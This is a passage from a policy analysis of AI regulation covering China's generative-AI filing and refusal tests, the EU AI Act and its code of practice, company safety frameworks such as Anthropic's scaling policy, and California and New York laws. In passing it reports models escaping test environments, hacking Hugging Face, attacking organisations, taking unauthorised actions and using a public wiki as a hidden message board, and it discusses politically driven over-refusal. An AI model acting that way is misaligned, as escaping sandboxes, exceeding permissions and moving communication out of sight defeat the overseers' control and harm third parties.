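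The 90% mark applies to the model's own output, before any filtering. A company therefore can't pass by putting a strict filter on a model that gives too many unacceptable answers. It must clean the training data, train the model to answer acceptably, and screen what users type in.

The limit on wrongful refusals is unusual among the regimes described so far. The Chinese test checks for errors in both directions, like the American test for child-resistant packaging, which checks that adults can open a package as well as that children can't. The questions a model should answer include some about China's political system, ethnic groups and history. But the company compiles both this list and the list of questions the model should refuse, so it can leave awkward questions off the list to be answered.

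Permission to release a model therefore depends partly on its measured performance, as approval does for new medicines. European conformity assessment also makes market access depend on written requirements. In China the pass marks are probably a minimum, because officials also question the model and don't publish their questions. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, since it can always adjust the model and try again, though some may spend a long time doing so.

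### How many services have filed, and how long they waited

Companies had completed filings for 1,245 services by 31 October 2026, according to the latest notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The earlier figures below are also the CAC's, as reported in Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025) and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The 2026 figures are the differences between the two latest totals.

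| Year | New filings | Total filings | Total registered apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 64 | 64 | Not given |
| 2024 | 238 | 302 | 105 |
| 2025 | 446 | 748 | 435 |
| 2026, to October | 497 | 1,245 | 955 |

In September and October 2026, the CAC completed 133 filings, more than two a day. At that pace, the review can hardly resemble the FDA's review of a new drug. In 2024, one of Bit Wise's lawyers said the CAC was already struggling to keep up and was considering reserving the full procedure for high-risk models.

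The CAC publishes neither waiting times nor refusals, so there is no reliable average. The best evidence is anecdotal:

- Some companies initially waited several months, according to Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*.
- Baidu offered its Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023. It could open the service to everyone only in August, when regulators approved a first batch of eight models.
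- Apple began releasing its Apple Intelligence features in the US in October 2024. A JP Morgan analyst predicted that regulatory uncertainty could delay them in China until late 2025 or beyond, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Faces Complex Approval Process in China* (2024). The filing for iPads and laptops came through only in November 2026, as reported by Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

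Apple's case probably overstates the normal wait. A foreign company may need a Chinese partner's model, and finding one takes time too.

### Entry into the market

MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble* attributes the late start of Chinese chatbots to heavy regulation. Sheehan adds that some companies looked at the requirements and moved to industrial uses of AI instead, though neither source gives the number of companies that did so.

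Growth since then has been fast. China had 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, up 141.7% in a year, according to China Daily's *China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users* (2026). About 55,000 generative AI companies were founded in the first half of 2026, 28% more than a year earlier, according to MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026*. These totals can't show the filing rule's effect, because nobody knows how many companies would have started without it. The rule took effect across China on the same day, so there is no unaffected region to compare. A study like Rogers's on medical devices might compare public chatbots with business software that isn't subject to the full procedure, but nobody appears to have published one.

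### What the models refuse to say

The effect on answers is better documented. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When the questions were in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the five others between 0% and 2.8%. Some answers were false. For example, one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist.

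Training data could explain part of this gap, since Chinese text has been censored for years. Pan and Xu therefore also asked their questions in English. Refusals fell, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. The gap between Chinese and foreign models also narrowed on less sensitive topics, which makes general technical weakness an unlikely cause. ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the lowest refusal rate, was the only one released before the Measures took effect. This suggests that regulation may have increased refusals, but it is only one model, and Pan and Xu say their design can't establish that regulation was the cause.

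*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on political requests that were identical except for the setting. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional country. They also refused requests to organise people more readily than requests to express an opinion, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government. General caution would not explain this behaviour. The greater resistance to organising matches earlier research, which found that Chinese social media censors mainly target collective action.

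Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that American models also gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. CAC testing can't explain this pattern in these models, so the text they learned from is the likelier source.

These refusal rates also cast doubt on the 5% limit. A company risks trouble if its model says something forbidden but very little if the model refuses too often, so it is safer for the company to let the model over-refuse.

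No published study measures whether the regime has reduced harm to users, such as fraud, dangerous medical advice or leaks of personal data.

### Weapons, hacking and open models

The standard's 31 risks fall into five groups: political and other prohibited content, discrimination, commercial violations such as stealing trade secrets, violations of individuals' rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The list does not include helping to make a weapon, helping to break into a computer system, or escaping human control. A tester could perhaps fit the first two under "other content prohibited by laws", but no company has to write questions about them.

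The pass marks would be a poor fit for such dangers anyway. Singer and Sheehan note that censors can tolerate a few political slips from a chatbot because each reaches one user, whereas a social media post can spread to millions. A weapon design needs to reach only one person to do harm, and, as with Fable 5's new classifier, an attacker can keep trying until an attempt gets through.

*中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview by the law firm Han Kun, ends with new 2026 measures on services that imitate human companions. The CAC's latest batch of filings includes one such service and three that run on phones. For models that run on a device, the standard requires a keyword check on the device itself, with regular updates when the device is online.

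China has mostly addressed frontier risks through voluntary measures. Sixteen companies announced safety commitments around the start of 2025, and a government-backed association that calls itself China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes followed a few weeks later, but neither can block a release.

Another limit is that the Measures regulate services and don't mention publishing model weights. DeepSeek has to file the chatbot it offers to the Chinese public, but a user abroad who downloads a DeepSeek model and runs it privately needs no filing number from the CAC. Liu and colleagues note that a restriction trained into the weights, unlike a filter, is present in every copy. They found the extra sensitivity to China in open-weight models too, so some of the political restrictions have probably reached users abroad.

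### The case for the regime and the case against it

Sheehan defends China's approach by arguing that the country largely caught up with the United States during four years in which it had the world's most burdensome AI rules. He doesn't credit the rules for this, because he thinks talent, capital and computing power mattered far more. By 2026, capital and computing power had helped American companies regain some of their lead. He claims only that regulation and competitiveness can coexist. He also thinks it helped that China wrote narrow rules, revised them quickly and left the details to standards that companies helped write. Officials who had only a crude grasp of algorithms in 2022 learned by meeting developers and reading their test results.

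That growth is fair evidence that pre-release testing need not cripple an industry. It is weaker evidence that the testing did little commercial harm. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, so a company waiting for its filing number was not losing customers to the foreign market leader. The same delay might do more harm in a country with an open market. The growth also came after the CAC had softened its draft rules.

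The main criticism is that the same procedure enforces censorship. The Jamestown Foundation, a US think tank, says it affects development because companies must keep politically sensitive material out of training data and filter it from answers. Zou and Zhang, two legal scholars, likewise say the Measures focus particularly on the safety of information content.

Another government could use China's standard for different risks, keeping the question banks, pass marks and test accounts but testing for help with nerve agents instead of subversion. It could even drop the filing and let companies certify themselves. The filing is harder to separate from censorship. The CAC can delay a service indefinitely based on questions it doesn't publish, and it doesn't report which services it has delayed. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company is waiting because its chatbot gave a child dangerous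 advice or because it discussed a protest. Publishing refusals with reasons and allowing appeals to someone outside the agency would make this visible, but a censor has little reason to do either.

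## The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act has two main sets of rules. One covers AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring, medicine and policing, which the law labels "high-risk". The other covers developers of general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT. Under both, most companies can start selling without waiting for official approval, unlike under China's filing rule, but they must do a good deal of work first and officials can intervene afterwards.

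### What a high-risk system must have

Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), set seven requirements for high-risk AI systems. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk because hiring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and a tool that profiles people can't claim the exemption for minor tasks.

| Article | Requirement | What it could mean for the hiring tool | Kind |
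|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Manage risks throughout the system's life | Find that it marks down people with career breaks, and correct that | Paperwork that should lead to a control |
| 10 | Use suitable data and check it for bias | Add examples from groups the data neglects | Control, with records |
| 11 | Write technical documentation | Describe the design, data and test results | Paperwork |
| 12 | Log events automatically | Store what the tool did and when | Paperwork, though the software produces it |
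| 13 | Give users clear instructions | Warn employers about jobs for which the ranking is unreliable | Paperwork |
| 14 | Design for human oversight | Let a recruiter overrule or stop the tool | Control |
| 15 | Make the system accurate, robust and secure | Block hidden text that an applicant adds to a CV to fool the tool | Control |

The Act sets no minimum test scores. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and leaves the detail to technical standards. China's standard, by contrast, requires 90% of a chatbot's sampled answers to be acceptable.

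### Who checks it before sale

*Conformity assessment* is the check that a high-risk system meets these requirements. It must happen before the system goes on sale, but the *provider*, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, usually does the checking. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, set out who checks what:

- For hiring, education, policing and most other listed uses, the provider checks its own system. This is self-certification.
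- For biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, the provider can check its own work only if it has fully applied official standards. Otherwise it needs a *notified body*, an outside assessor that a national authority has designated.
- For AI in products such as medical devices and toys, the provider follows the procedure in that product's own safety law.
- Cars are outside the procedure and remain under type approval.

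A biometric system that needs a certificate from a notified body is in effect subject to a permission requirement. Whether it needs one depends partly on whether the relevant standards are ready, so a delay in writing them can mean that a provider who would otherwise have self-certified must get prior approval.

Jacobs and colleagues criticise the rule for products, under which AI in a toy or a medical device counts as high-risk only if the product's own law already demands outside assessment. Legislators wrote those laws with other hazards in mind, so an AI component could escape the requirements because the product around it is mechanically harmless. All four researchers work for Germany's accreditation body, which supervises assessors, so they have a professional interest in outside checks.

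The Commission, the EU's executive, can move hiring tools and the other self-certified uses to outside assessment without a new law. Under Article 43(6), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, it must consider how well self-checking prevents harm and whether the outside assessors, called notified bodies, have the capacity to do the work. Few of the regimes described so far include a way to switch between self-certification and outside assessment based on evidence.

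### The hiring tool from design to use

Some of the provider's steps change the tool, and the rest record or declare something about it.

- **Steps that change the tool:** correcting biased data, fixing the risks that testing finds, building in the recruiter's override, and protecting the software against errors and manipulation.
- **Steps that record it:** writing the documentation and instructions, keeping logs, running a quality management system (a set of written company procedures), checking the file against the requirements, signing a declaration of conformity, adding the CE mark, and entering the tool in an EU database.

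After the sale, the provider must monitor the tool, report serious incidents, and fix or withdraw the tool if it breaks the rules. The employer must assign a competent person to oversee the tool, tell applicants and workers' representatives about it, and keep the logs for at least six months. Only the oversight directly protects applicants, although those who know about the tool can at least complain.

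### Late standards and later dates

None of these rules apply to the hiring tool yet. The rules for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. The amendment also moved machinery from the main procedure to the separate machinery safety law.

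The reason was a lack of preparation. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that legislators wanted companies to have standards and guidelines before the requirements took effect. National authorities were also late. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their point of contact for enforcement, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026).

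To ease the shortage of assessors, the amendment allows notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices to assess the AI in those products too, if they meet certain conditions. These bodies have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act.

Systems already on the market get a further concession. If the company starts selling its hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling it indefinitely without meeting the requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. Tools meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. This exemption resembles the protection that the backfit rule gives existing nuclear plants. One awkward side effect is that a vendor may lose the exemption by redesigning its tool to remove a bias.

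### What compliance costs

The best-known cost estimates date from 2021, before legislators had settled the text. The Commission's proposal put the cost of meeting the requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. A supporting study by the think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone put the cost at €29,277 for a company that was not already doing any of the required work.

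| Requirement | Estimated cost per system |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Documentation and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Training data | €2,763 |

On these figures, about 73% of the money goes on the system and 27% on documents. But the table leaves out the quality management system, which the study estimated would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. Critics' figure of €400,000 for a small firm is close to the top of that range plus one year's maintenance. A company with a single product and no quality management system would spend roughly seven to eleven times as much on setting one up as on the five requirements in the table. A large firm that already has one would spend far less, which is the advantage for incumbents that Biber and Ruhl describe in permits.

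In the 2026 amendment, the European Union accepted that the early forecasts were too low. It described the burden as "heavier than expected" and blamed the late standards and assessment arrangements, but gave no new figure. It also let all small and medium-sized firms, not just the very smallest, use a simplified quality management system.

### General-purpose models and the code of practice

The Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, if those models have *systemic risk*, meaning that they could cause large-scale harm across the EU. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will.

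Under Article 55, developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk must test their models, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its hardware secure. These duties have applied since August 2025. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show compliance in some other way.

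The code's Safety and Security chapter has ten commitments:

| Commitment | Kind |
|---|---|
| 1. Write a safety and security framework | Paperwork |
| 2. Identify systemic risks | Assessment |
| 3. Analyse them, including by testing the model | Assessment |
| 4. Decide whether they are acceptable, and proceed only if so | The developer's own veto |
| 5. Apply safety mitigations | Control |
| 6. Apply security mitigations | Control |
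| 7. Send the AI Office a report on each model | Disclosure duty |
| 8. Assign responsibility for risks within the company | Management |
| 9. Report serious incidents | Disclosure duty |
| 10. Keep further records and publish summaries where necessary | Paperwork and disclosure |

Safety mitigations are measures such as filtering training data, training the model to refuse, screening requests and answers, and opening access in stages. Security mitigations protect the model's weights from theft, including by the developer's own staff. The code is right to separate them, because someone who steals the weights can run the model without screening requests or answers, and guarding a data centre does not stop a paying customer from asking the model for help with a weapon.

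The fourth commitment is the closest thing in the code to a permit, but developers approve their own models using criteria they wrote. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can question the decision but does not make it.

### Whether a model needs consent

Developers do not need the AI Office's approval to release a general-purpose model. A developer that has signed the code must send the Office its model report by the time it releases the model, but the full report can come up to 15 business days later if the developer sends an interim one first. The public may therefore be using the model before the Office has the full report.

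Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. However, no article of the Act makes the release date depend on the result. The scheme is closest to the notice-of-intent system that Biber and Ruhl describe.

There is a small exception for finished systems. If a developer builds a high-risk system on its own model and that system needs outside assessment, the 2026 amendment makes the AI Office responsible for the assessment before sale. A notified body carries it out on the Commission's behalf, and the provider pays. This will mostly affect biometric systems, since the amendment leaves AI in regulated products to other authorities. A facial recognition system could need a certificate even though its underlying model did not.

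Once a model is available, the Office has considerable power. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, lists four articles:

- Article 91 lets it demand documents and information.
- Article 92 lets it test a model and demand access to it.
- Article 93 lets it order a developer to comply or reduce a risk, and lets it restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher.

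The fines also apply to misleading answers and refusals to give access. Boeing, by contrast, broke no rule when it withheld its ten-second test result from the FAA.

Article 93 sets conditions that the June 2026 directive against Fable 5 lacked. The Office can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It can also open a structured dialogue first, in which the developer may offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. A company in Anthropic's position would know what officials had to establish, and would probably keep its product on sale for longer while they did so, which is a drawback if the danger is real. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that would do the testing had 36 staff in July 2026.

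### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent these formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Cornelißen puts the number of recipients at more than 30. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases".

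He was responding to a series of incidents. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

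In October the Commission sent requests to both companies, which Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the law's first enforcement test. According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), both had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Office's requests to advanced developers covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. One question was whether developers run their models in environments the models can't escape, so the requests covered a technical control as well as documents.

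*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises Bloomberg reporting that formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or January 2027. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. By early December the Commission had announced no order, recall or fine against any model developer.

The companies may have a defence because the Act exempts research and testing that take place before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk, but legal experts doubt that the law extends that far. If the exemption applies, the Act is weakest when a sandbox is the main protection. The licensing scheme in *Certified Safe* would not have this gap because it starts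 before training.

### Documents and safety

Critics can argue that the Act treats well-documented systems as safe. A company selling a hiring tool can complete its assessment, sign the declaration and add the CE mark without anyone outside the company ever running the software. Nobody has to show that the tool ranks candidates with a particular level of accuracy, or that recruiters use the option to override it. Only two of the ten safety and security commitments in the code of practice require controls.

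The best reply is that an outsider can rarely observe a control directly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the provider's documents describe a way for recruiters to override the system's rankings, but the logs show that recruiters spent an average of three seconds on each of 40,000 rankings and changed 12. The override exists but protects almost nobody, and an inspector could learn that only from the logs. Boeing's outdated hazard table for the 737 MAX also supports this view.

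This reply works only if somebody reads the documents. For general-purpose models, the code's signatories send reports to the Office without being asked, and the Office has begun to question developers about them. After OpenAI filed a report on agents that had used an Austrian wiki as a message board, Regnier said that such reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the planned remedies. The complaint has more force for systems like the hiring tool, whose documentation can stay in the company's files until a national authority requests it. Most member states were slow even to name a contact point.

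Under the 2026 amendment, since 2 December 2026 companies may not sell an AI system that foreseeably produces child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this. The amendment's preamble gives examples of suitable safeguards, including cleaned training data, refusal training and content classifiers. Companies don't need a certificate for these safeguards, and an inspector who doubts the ones against fake sexual images can test them by trying to get past them.

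The same approach would be harder to apply to hiring, because a single rejection can't prove bias the way a single forbidden image proves that a filter failed. An inspector would need the results for hundreds of applicants, along with enough information to compare similar applicants. Records are therefore more useful for the hiring tool than for the image generator, and it matters more that an authority asks for them.

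## Company safety frameworks and the US state laws built on them

The EU's code of practice calls for developers to write a safety framework, a policy that sets out which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Some companies already had one, including Anthropic, which published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for the EU's AI Act and for state laws in California and New York. Illinois has since passed a similar law.

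### How a framework works

A framework has four parts. The table shows them for the danger that a model helps people with only basic scientific training make a chemical or biological weapon. The example comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July.

| Part | What Anthropic's policy says | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The model can significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use such a weapon | Neither (it triggers the rest) |
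| Evaluation | Staff test the model and publish the evidence in a risk report every three to six months | Neither |
| Safeguards | Classifiers, exemptions for trusted users only, rewards for people who find bypasses, and security for the weights | Technical controls |
| Decision | The chief executive and the "responsible scaling officer", who oversees the policy, judge whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead | A permission requirement the company sets itself |

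For a team inside Anthropic, the last row works much like a permit, since the team can't release its model until two named people agree. But the company can rewrite the conditions, as any developer can with its own commitments.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind use the same design with different names. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) sets "High" and "Critical" levels for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. A staff group advises the company's leaders, who make the decisions. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". For a model that reaches one, it calls for a safety case before release, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.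 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared twelve companies' policies and found that they share most of their parts, including thresholds, security for model weights, and conditions for halting release or development.

Companies sometimes halt their own work over safety concerns. OpenAI stopped some work in August 2026 after concluding that it could pose critical cybersecurity risks, and Anthropic paused some training and evaluations after its agents took unauthorised actions, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (2026).

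### The promise Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic's decision to release a model depended on whether its safeguards were ready. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed that rule. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which the company says it can't commit to alone. It argues that the risk to society depends on all developers together, and that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

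Two promises to delay remain, and both depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until it matches their precautions.

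The conditions are hard to meet. Amodei wrote in November that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could seldom have clear evidence that nobody else was close. A single careless or secretive competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the other promise. Under the policy, Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, which leaves the decision to its own judgement.

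The best argument for the change is that the old promise was probably not credible. A company that believes its own pause would make the world less safe has a reason to reinterpret its thresholds when they would require one, and outsiders may learn more from a policy that admits this. The new version also requires broader approval if Anthropic's case for going ahead rests largely on the risks that other developers already impose. The chief executive and the officer can't approve it alone. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose the board, must also agree.

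The weakness is that every developer can make the same argument about every other developer. The new text treats a missing control as something to explain, whereas the old text treated it as a reason to stop.

Anthropic also added goals and publicly grades itself on them. One was to build an internal method that could find ways past its biological and chemical weapons classifiers as well as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for bypasses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. Unlike most published commitments, this goal concerns how well a control works, but Anthropic set the target and judged the result itself.

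### Crossing a threshold without stopping

In November 2026 Anthropic reached one of its own thresholds for AI systems that speed up AI research. One way to meet it is for AI progress to run at double its previous rate, plausibly because AI is doing the research. In the policy's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, which multiplies effective computing by nine. At double that rate, effective computing would multiply by 9 × 9 = 81 in a year.

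Anthropic has revised the threshold while trying to define it precisely. Under the July version, the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI's help. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, but that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

On 10 November Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had published a system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which said that this model probably had not. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because the filing concerns the direction of the company's research and the system card concerns one model. An outside review, METR's *Review of the "Risks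 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR had access to private data for the review, and Anthropic could redact the published version.

Version 2.2 had a similar threshold, and Anthropic would have had to hold back a model that crossed it until the matching safeguards were in place. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to carry out a list of plans, such as ambitious security research and comprehensive logs of its AI development, and to get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report on such a model. Several of these requirements are real controls, but none is a condition for continuing.

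### The training delay and the 14-day wait

Anthropic slowed down anyway. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay of 30 November, the chief executive rejected a general halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first, but argued for slowing down. He announced two steps:

- Anthropic put off the start of *pretraining*, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its security and alignment by then.
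- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research into making future models more capable.

Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards catch up.

The training delay is a permission requirement the company imposes on itself, because the work can't start until its leaders are satisfied. The 14-day wait is closer to a rate limit on how fast a new model can contribute to its successor, because it ends automatically and needs no one's approval. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) interpreted the 14-day wait as a sign of commercial pressure.

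Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which models how fast AI could advance, estimated what each step would do (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the group's latest model separately for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

| Measure | What it postpones | Median or central estimate | Source |
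|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

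The effects are small because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the training delay and can use the previous model, which is only slightly behind, during the 14 days. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low. The estimates have very wide ranges, and since they all come from one model of AI progress, their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

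Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extreme capabilities. Waiting 14 days at each generation would then add a delay of roughly 84 days at most, even if all research stopped during each wait. Häggström, who wants the companies to stop altogether, says Anthropic's offer is so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless.

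Amodei says the training delay was mainly meant to give Anthropic time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, not to postpone dangerous capabilities. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also moved over 100 staff to safety work. If those repairs prevent a theft of the weights, the six-week delay was worthwhile, even if it had little effect on when anything else happened. The estimate of two to three days can't measure that benefit, and neither can the number of issues fixed, since most may have been minor.

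Outsiders also can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if such a public announcement were false, it would invite a whistleblower. Anthropic has let outside evaluators work inside the company, and they could check. But they would have trouble judging whether the delay should end in January, because Anthropic has not published a test that the next model must pass before training starts.

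### The November statement against Anthropic

The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" twelve days before the essay and one day before Anthropic's record stock market listing. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its organisers cite the promise dropped in February. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including Nobel laureates and winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), whose co-author Hendrycks directs the centre.

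In the essay, Amodei defends the strategy that the statement attacks. He calls it a "race to the top", in which a leading company adopts good practices and rivals copy them to compete for staff and customers. He concedes that leading also speeds up the field and that Anthropic has made many mistakes, but says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the strategy is not worthwhile if the leading company's standards are too low.

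The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether a careful leading company makes its rivals safer or only faster, and a framework can't settle that. Since February, Anthropic has loosened its rules in one month and held itself back in another, and both decisions were its own. State laws are meant to give outsiders some influence over such decisions.

### What the state laws require

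California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500m that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

- **Published:** a safety framework, which the developer must "write, implement, comply with" and update at least once a year, and a report with each new frontier model that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk.
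- **Reported:** critical safety incidents, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers also send the office regular summaries of the risks from using models internally.
- **Audited:** nothing. The framework must describe how the developer uses outside assessors.
- **Consent:** none. The report on a new model can appear on the day of release.
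- **Prescribed controls:** none. The framework must explain how the developer applies safeguards and secures its weights, but the law doesn't say which safeguards or how strong.
- **Penalties:** up to $1m per violation, in cases that only the state's attorney general can bring.

The law also protects employees who report serious dangers and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework.

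New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the same plan. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them, and fines rise to $3m for repeat violations. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 went further by barring developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, though it did not require them to get permission before release. Governor Kathy Hochul and legislators then agreed on a version without that ban. Amodei wants any federal law to let states set stricter rules.

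### Whether the law secures the controls or the text

SB 53 goes beyond disclosure by making a company's promises legally binding. If a developer's framework says it will run a classifier on every request, switching the classifier off breaks the law. But the developer chooses what to promise. Suppose one company's framework says its filters will block 95% of requests for help with weapons, while another's says only that it will apply appropriate safeguards. The first company would violate its framework if its filters blocked only 90%, but the second could block 60% and argue that it had complied.

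SB 53 also lets the developer change its promise, provided it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Anthropic's February rewrite would have complied, since the company published the new policy immediately with a long explanation. Publication still puts some pressure on companies, because the organisers of the November statement could point to exactly what Anthropic had removed. But that pressure relies on embarrassment, and more than 1,000 signatures did not stop the stock market listing.

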